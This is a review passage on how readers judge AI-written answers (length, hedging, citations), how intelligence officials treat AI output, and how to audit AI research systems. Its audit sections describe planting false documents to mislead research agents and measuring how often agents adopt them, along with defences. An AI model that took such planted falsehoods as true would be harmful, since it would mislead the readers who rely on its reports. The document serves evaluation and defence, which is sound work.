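The explanations conveyed little of the information in the token probabilities, and participants generally overestimated how often the models were right. Token probabilities did much better in this study than they did for Xu and colleagues' small search agent. This may be because the researchers read them from a single letter or a true-or-false verdict, so the same answer could not be worded in different ways.

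The second experiment, with another 179 people, tested explanations of three lengths, which the models wrote to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words.

Participants were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after bare statements. The data were 25 times as probable if the difference between long and short explanations was real as if it wasn't, and more than 100 times as probable for the difference between short explanations and bare statements. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the differences. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their separation score was 0.54 with long explanations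 and 0.57 with bare statements.

This is good evidence about length, although it doesn't quite hold constant the evidence that readers see. A long explanation gives reasons, which may justifiably make a reader more confident. But a model can also write reasons for a wrong answer, and the participants mostly couldn't tell the difference.

Participants were also much less confident when the model's answer was worded as uncertain. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because the warnings were of limited use to people who knew too little about the subjects and had nowhere else to look. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were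 right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Two newer studies come closer to testing the effect of smooth prose. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models repeatedly rewrote scientific texts, and people rated how appropriate the level of confidence was in the originals and in the versions produced after about 100 rounds. One text began with many hedges and became more assertive. Its rating rose from 3.72 to 4.74, but readers may have been responding to the lost hedges. Another text was assertive from the start, and its rating still rose from 3.65 to 4.41. This is better evidence for the effect of polish because the text had fewer hedges to lose, although the rewriting may also have removed awkward details. People's intentions to act on the texts did not rise in proportion to the ratings.

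*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people who edited AI-written abstracts were more confident in their edits than people who edited human-written ones. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable the editors found the text. This fits the hypothesis, but the editors were improving a text, not deciding whether to believe it. The editors also rated readability themselves, so something else about the abstracts could have raised both their ratings and their confidence.

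Experiments on short answers support the claim that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment. The claim about smoothness is mostly an inference, because none of these studies varied smoothness alone.

Applying either effect to a report of several pages is also an inference. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer answers, and their longest explanations were about a paragraph long. A ten-page synthesis might impress readers more, bore them, or give a specialist more chances to catch a mistake. *U-Lens* (2026) describes one way to find out what readers notice in long answers, which is to have them think aloud while reading and highlight anything that seems uncertain. This can reveal which passages raise doubts, but it also prompts people to look for problems, which a busy reader may not do.

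Clear prose may have benefits too. A reader can check "the freighter docked on Tuesday" against a port record, but can do little with "recent port activity". A clear argument also makes a missing step easier to see. Readers pick up something from AI answers, since participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong. But the study didn't compare clear and unclear wording, so it doesn't show that clarity was the reason. The evidence so far is not a good reason to make AI reports clumsier on purpose.

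### Expressions of doubt

An earlier experiment tested the effect of expressing doubt more cleanly than anyone has tested the effect of smooth writing. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all use the web. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and made only small changes. Half of the answers were wrong.

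One group saw the AI answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
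| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people who saw a wrong AI answer did much worse than people who saw no AI answer. That comparison makes the AI look worse than it would in ordinary use, because few people would keep using a search engine that was wrong half the time.

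Hedging can make people reject correct answers. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, people were correct 95% of the time when the AI gave a right answer without a hedge, and 83% when it gave a right answer with one. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. The table doesn't show these drops because it averages hedged and unhedged answers.

Whether hedging helps readers overall depends on how often the system is right. Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, so readers couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. If the effects were the same elsewhere, random first-person hedging would do more harm than good in a system that was right more than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which raised accuracy by 15 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 12 on right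 ones, the threshold would be about 57%. These rough figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that an accurate system should hedge only where it has a reason to.

Hedging had little effect on how much people trusted the system. Its average trustworthiness rating was 3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. Willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 with first-person hedges, but did not fall with impersonal ones. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they did less to correct users' mistakes.

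The choice of phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance. The task was also a simulated trivia game in which people had little to go on except the phrase, whereas readers of a real report would also have the evidence and the sources to consider.

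Newer trials have tested visual signals of uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, some participants saw the model's uncertainty marked token by token, and others saw it marked on larger units called relations. Those with the token-level display agreed with the AI more often and were more confident in their own answers, by about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups were about equally confident in the AI's answers.

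Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and inflation. For one group, green highlights marked statements that had valid references, and orange highlights marked those that had conflicting evidence online. The highlights lowered trust even when some were green, and lowered it further when all were orange.

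Li and Aral asked about trust in the particular answer, whereas Kim and colleagues asked about trust in the system in general, so this result may not contradict the finding that expressing doubt lowers trust only a little. People may also be right to trust an answer less when it contains disputed claims. It is more worrying that they spent less time on the highlighted answers, because a warning is meant to make them look more closely. Kim and colleagues found the reverse with impersonal hedges, where people spent 2.2 minutes on a hedged answer and 1.8 on an unhedged one.

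### Citations that few people open

Citations let readers check a report, but they can also reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations linked to search results relevant to the answer, and for others they were random links taken from other people's questions.

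Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones by 0.27 less, or about 0.13. That gain is little more than the margin of error on either the 0.39 or the 0.27. The true margin is probably wider, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten of them.

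Li and Aral found a clearer effect of references on trust, but no significant difference between good and bad ones. A bad reference lowered ratings by an estimated 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. But the bad version of an answer had only one reference replaced with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. For two of the nine questions, they replaced nothing because Google's original references were already wrong. So the result shows that readers don't notice one bad reference among several, but not that they would trust an answer whose references were all bad. The benefit of having references was significant for only three of the nine questions.

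People in Ding and colleagues' study checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and checking meant just moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. Of the people who had citations, 42% checked at least one during the session. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because they may check what they already doubt. Those who came across a random link did not become noticeably less trusting of later answers.

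The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were more diligent, perhaps because the questions were medical and had a right answer. They opened a link for roughly a third of the questions but reported using the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source, and one participant assumed an answer was right if the title agreed with it. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff check citations should therefore count clicks and not rely on asking them.

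Checking citations occasionally is also a weak defence. Suppose a report has 30 citations, three of them bad, and a reader has a 10% chance of opening each one. The reader will miss all three bad citations 73% of the time. Checking the few claims that decide the conclusion would be a better use of the same effort.

### Analysts and senior officials

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public who had nothing at stake. Intelligence professionals are trained to doubt sources, but there is much less research on how they read AI output.

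*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of British officials, carried out for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and commissioned by two UK intelligence bodies. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to make decisions about a threat to an election, using invented results from an AI classifier, a program that sorts items into categories.

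The officials examined the AI results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They asked for corroboration from sources they could interpret, and they trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. If anything, they were too cautious to act, and one admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

That is evidence that decision-makers don't simply believe whatever a machine produces, but it tells us little about how they respond to fluent prose. The officials were reading classifier results, and they knew that AI had produced them and that researchers were watching. No comparison group received the same results under a human analyst's name. In the ship case, the standard format made the report look vetted, and the commanders apparently did not know at first that an AI had written it.

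Research on analysts themselves has barely begun. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sets out a plan to show analysts AI outputs that express uncertainty in different ways and interview them about how they interpret each. The interviews had not yet taken place when the laboratory published the report in July 2025, so its findings come from a review of earlier work. In one study it covers, intelligence analysts responded slightly more to probability words than to visual displays, but were inconsistent with every format. In another, users who knew how uncertain a system was lost less trust in it after it failed. This result matters to agencies that fear caveats will put readers off, because disclosing a system's uncertainty early may preserve more of their trust later.

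Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, especially when short of time. She also expects AI to influence how analysts frame a question before they start weighing evidence, and to draw them towards mainstream interpretations. Her essay, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, appeared in the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, and contains no data of its own. Her first point fits what Steyvers and colleagues found among the public, but nobody has shown that it holds for trained analysts.

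Pfaff's overtrusting analysts and the wary officials in the CETaS exercise could easily work in the same organization. An analyst who uses a chatbot every day gets used to it and has a deadline, while a senior official may see AI results only occasionally and has to answer for the decision. If the two work together, the analyst may accept a weak claim and pass it on in a form that gives the official no reason to be wary.

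Pfaff wants reports to show which parts came from AI and to describe the prompts. Most of the people Hughes and colleagues spoke to thought that final reports usually need to mention only that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for accounting for its errors. A bare label seems to make people more cautious. Li and Aral's participants were less willing to share an answer when they believed AI had written it than when the same text appeared as an ordinary search result. They also trusted it less, although that difference did not hold up in one of the researchers' checks. But *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites an experiment in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

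## Testing a system before relying on it

A newsroom or agency can find out how often an AI system is right by testing it on questions with known answers. A label that makes readers doubt every AI report, true or false, is a poor substitute for knowing this.

### Past questions with known answers

Suppose an agency once had to judge what a freighter was carrying, and customs officers later opened the crates. Auditors can gather the documents that existed before the inspection, including the inaccurate ones, have the system write a report from those alone, and compare the report with what the officers found. Fifty cases like this would make a reasonable first test.

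The test set should include routine cases as well as famous mistakes. If every question comes from a past failure, a system that always rejects the obvious answer will do well. The set should also include some questions that have no answer. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, asked an AI search tool which other nations took part in a US air strike on Syria in 2017. None did, but the tool gave a wrong answer. It also failed their other trick question, apparently because it always found some passage that could pass for an answer.

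It is hard to keep the answers away from the system being tested. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compares AI investment research with professional reports. The researchers generated the AI reports after the professionals had published theirs, and sometimes after the company had announced its earnings. They told the agent to use only sources from before a cutoff date, and nearly all of its citations complied. But an agent can read a later page without citing it, and the model may have learned the outcome in training.

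Testing a system on a closed collection of documents, with no web access, keeps out pages published later. Auditors can also ask the model each question without any documents and drop the ones it can already answer correctly. Questions whose answers are unpublished are safer still. Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, took questions from 25 medical reviews, five of them still unpublished, so the chatbots could not have had access to those five.

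### One change at a time

A good score doesn't show whether the system weighed the sources or followed whichever claim appeared most often. Auditors can find out by rerunning each question with a single change to the documents.

| Change | What a sound system does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives much the same answer as before |
| Add four copies of one report | Keeps the same likelihood and counts the copies as one source |
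| Remove the most important source | Lowers its likelihood or confidence, and drops claims that only that source supported |
| Reverse the order of the documents | Gives the same answer |
| Relabel an anonymous post as a government report | Gives the claim more weight, but still checks it against the other evidence |
| Insert a harmless falsehood | Rejects it, or attributes it and mentions the evidence against it |

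Exact copies are the easiest version of the repetition test, so auditors should also try reworded ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a sound literature review must not count several papers on the same dataset as independent evidence. A harder test would therefore add a second paper that analyses the same data as the first.

The relabelling test has no single right result, because a real government report deserves more weight than an anonymous post. But the system fails if it adopts a claim that the other documents refute.

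The unchanged run matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises this as an obstacle to trusting these models in intelligence work. Auditors should run each version several times and compare the effect of a change with the variation between runs of the same version.

Auditors should also compare results question by question. Suppose the system answers 35 of 50 questions correctly, but only 27 after they add the copies. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, a gap this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. But the questions are the same, so auditors can look only at the answers that changed. If 10 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

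Zhu and colleagues provide a good model for the planted falsehood. They kept their false documents off the public web. They first ran every task without these documents, and no report reached any of the false conclusions, so the later errors must have come from the documents. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the falsehood rather than merely mentioning it.

*DRNOISE* usefully measures how often an agent gives the planted answer on tasks that it got right without the false document. In one pair of runs, GPT-5.4 did this on 68 of 81 tasks, or 84%. With a simpler keyword search, it got only 23 tasks right without the false document, and then gave the planted answer on all 23. The agent was at least as easy to mislead with the keyword search, even though its score fell by less, from 23 to 0 rather than from 81 to 12.

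Auditors should repeat the tests after any attempt to fix a problem. Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one open-source agent, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence lowered this to between 37% and 57%, and having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the three models, but for the third the rate was 62%, higher than with either defence alone.

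### How many claims to check, and which ones

If auditors check 100 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors just under 5% of the time (0.97^100). Higher rates would produce an error-free sample even less often, so auditors can rule them out with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so auditors would need about 300 claims without an error to show that the rate is below 1%. If they find one error in 100 claims, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

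This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster in particular reports. Checking two claims from each of 50 reports is therefore more informative than checking 20 claims from each of five. *CompareDR* (2026), which had people compare pairs of AI reports, deals with a similar problem by keeping both pairs from the same question together when it calculates margins of error.

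Random sampling also treats all claims alike. Suppose a system writes 50 reports of 40 claims each, and each report's conclusion depends on two of its claims. If a fifth of these decisive claims are wrong and everything else is right, the overall error rate is only 1%, or 20 claims in 2,000. More than a third of random samples of 100 claims would contain no errors. But if the errors fell independently, about 36% of the reports would have a conclusion that depends on at least one false claim.

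Auditors should therefore check all 100 decisive claims and a random sample of the others, and publish a separate error rate for each group. The random sample is useful because auditors can misjudge which claims are decisive.

Testers should also record how serious each error is. The EPPI Centre, a London research unit, used GPT-4o to classify 11,467 research records for a map of the literature on AI and equity. In its evaluation, 90% of classifications had no errors, 6% had minor errors and 4% had major ones. If the evaluation was representative, about 460 records have major errors, which a combined error rate of 10% would not show.

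### When an AI marks the answers

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a language model do it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the model's mistakes distort the result. In the paper's example, the model accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones.

| True share of correct answers | Share the AI marks as correct |
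|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The marker makes a poor system look better than it is and a good one look worse. If auditors know both acceptance rates, they can correct the score:

True accuracy = (AI's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If the AI marker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a score of 84% implies a true accuracy of (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 90%. To measure those acceptance rates, people have to mark some of the same answers. If they mark 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 82% to 100% by Lee and colleagues' formula, however many more answers the AI marks.

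Simple software needs the same check. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) used a program to search tweets about disasters for the numbers in that day's official reports. The program found between 14% and 20% of them, depending on the disaster. A manual check confirmed only 4 of 25 matches, presumably because the same number often referred to something else. It also failed to confirm 5 of 50 cases in which the program had found no match. If those 5 are counted as missed matches, a program result of 17% should be corrected to about 11% (17% × 4/25 + 83% × 5/50). This estimate is rough because the manual samples are small.

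Auditors should also decide in advance exactly what counts as a good enough marker. Kumar's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 with a person on 100 items but didn't specify the statistic. All four AI markers passed on simple agreement, but only one passed on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance.

A marker's error rates may also differ from one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming equal error rates when comparing two models. That assumption is probably riskier when comparing AI with people. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), GPT and Claude models tended to rate AI-written peacebuilding reports significantly higher than human evaluators did.

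### What existing tests cover

In 2024, McMahon wrote pass criteria for two of ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards, the ones on separating information from judgment and on analysing alternatives. He chose them because a basic test would need only a simple AI tool and a sample set of documents. He recommended the experiment but reported no results. His surveillance example, which includes a later correction about the driver, already works like the tests described above. Software could check some of his criteria, such as whether the quoted words appear in the source, but a human marker needs to judge whether an alternative explanation is plausible.

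The Air University page, from the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing, asks how anyone can verify that a language model meets ICD 203's requirements for objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. It offers no answer. Political independence may be the hardest to test, but auditors could swap the names of two parties or countries in otherwise identical documents and check whether the model's judgment changes.

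*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews research on a similar standard, in which every claim is traceable, confidence is calibrated, the report shows where sources disagree, and an analyst has reviewed it. None of the papers it covers demonstrates a system that fully meets this standard. One of them, *CyberThreat-Eval*, found that models could draft structured reports, but none met analysts' standards on complex questions about who was behind an attack.

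Benchmarks for research agents cover different parts of the problem, and a high score on one says little about the others.

| Test | What it measures | Conflicting or false documents |
|---|---|---|
| *CompareDR* | Quality of 360 reports by nine research agents | None planted |
| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | AI investment reports against professional ones | None planted |
| *DRNOISE* | Correct answers on 100 tasks in a closed collection | One false document per task |
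| Zhu and colleagues | False conclusions in reports on 100 research tasks | One to five false documents per task |

CONFLICTS and RAMDocs also contain documents that disagree, but they don't test searching. Citation audits and ConflictScore can grade the reports from any of these tests. An organisation choosing a product should look first at the tests with false documents, because an agent can write excellent reports from good sources and still rely on the first bad one it finds.

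### Comparing AI with people

An error rate of 10% may be unacceptable or an improvement, depending on how often people make mistakes with the same documents. Nitzl and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They gave each of 29 German soldiers half an hour with 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The articles gave conflicting explanations, and about a third had nothing to do with the attack. Fourteen soldiers had AI search, summaries and automatic labelling of names and places, while the other 15 had only a keyword search.

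The soldiers with AI did significantly better on four of the seven groups of questions, mostly those with short factual answers. On the three groups that required longer arguments about ambiguous information, the difference could have been due to chance. But the AI group was ahead on 20 of the 21 questions, so a larger experiment might have found a benefit on those three groups too. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to those of seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average. The researchers used these analysts' answers as the answer key, so a mistake that the analysts shared would have counted as correct.

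*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two junior researchers reviewing the evidence on how new technology affects UK productivity, one with AI tools from early 2024 and one without. Most other studies gave the people with and without AI different sources. The researcher with AI finished in 90.5 hours, compared with 117.75 for the other. AI saved the most time in analysing papers, but the clients thought the human-only first draft was stronger, and the AI-assisted draft took longer to revise. The final versions were similar in quality but had only four references in common. With one person on each side, some of these differences may be due to the researchers rather than the tools.

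Kumar compared 261 AI-written reports on five disasters with 121 by humanitarian organisations. For Cyclone Idai, one AI marker scored the best AI version at 0.827 for covering the expected topics and the human reports at 0.821, effectively a tie. The other three markers scored the human reports higher. On the three disasters with the most official reports, the AI versions included only 5% to 11% of the official figures for the same day. They also left out details such as the date and issuing organisation more often than the human reports did.

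These gaps mostly reflect the sources, since the models had only tweets to work from. The models seem to have copied the figures they had fairly well. Between 85% and 90% of the numbers in their reports also appeared in the tweets, and the manual check confirmed 24 of 25 such matches.

An AI system's review can differ from a human one without being wrong. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that found five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) and added three others. One of those three came out after the human reviewers had finished searching, but scoring the system strictly against their list would still count it as a mistake.

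In some of these comparisons, people have judged the strength of evidence better than AI. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) found that when Claude wrote a review with little human help, the result seemed competent at first, but Claude had struggled to tell strong studies from weak ones. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models' overall risk-of-bias ratings of medical trials matched those of reviewers from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical evidence reviews, 57.5% or 70% of the time, depending on the type of rating.

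Human reviewers also disagree with one another, so a system shouldn't be expected to agree with them 100% of the time. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with people more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

An organisation can run a cleaner comparison on its own past questions by giving the same documents and deadline to analysts working alone, the AI system working alone, and analysts using the system. The markers should not know who wrote which report, but the style may give it away. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), some specialists picked out stock phrases as signs of AI writing. Auditors can reduce this problem by listing each report's claims in plain sentences,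 with their citations, and having the markers judge those lists.
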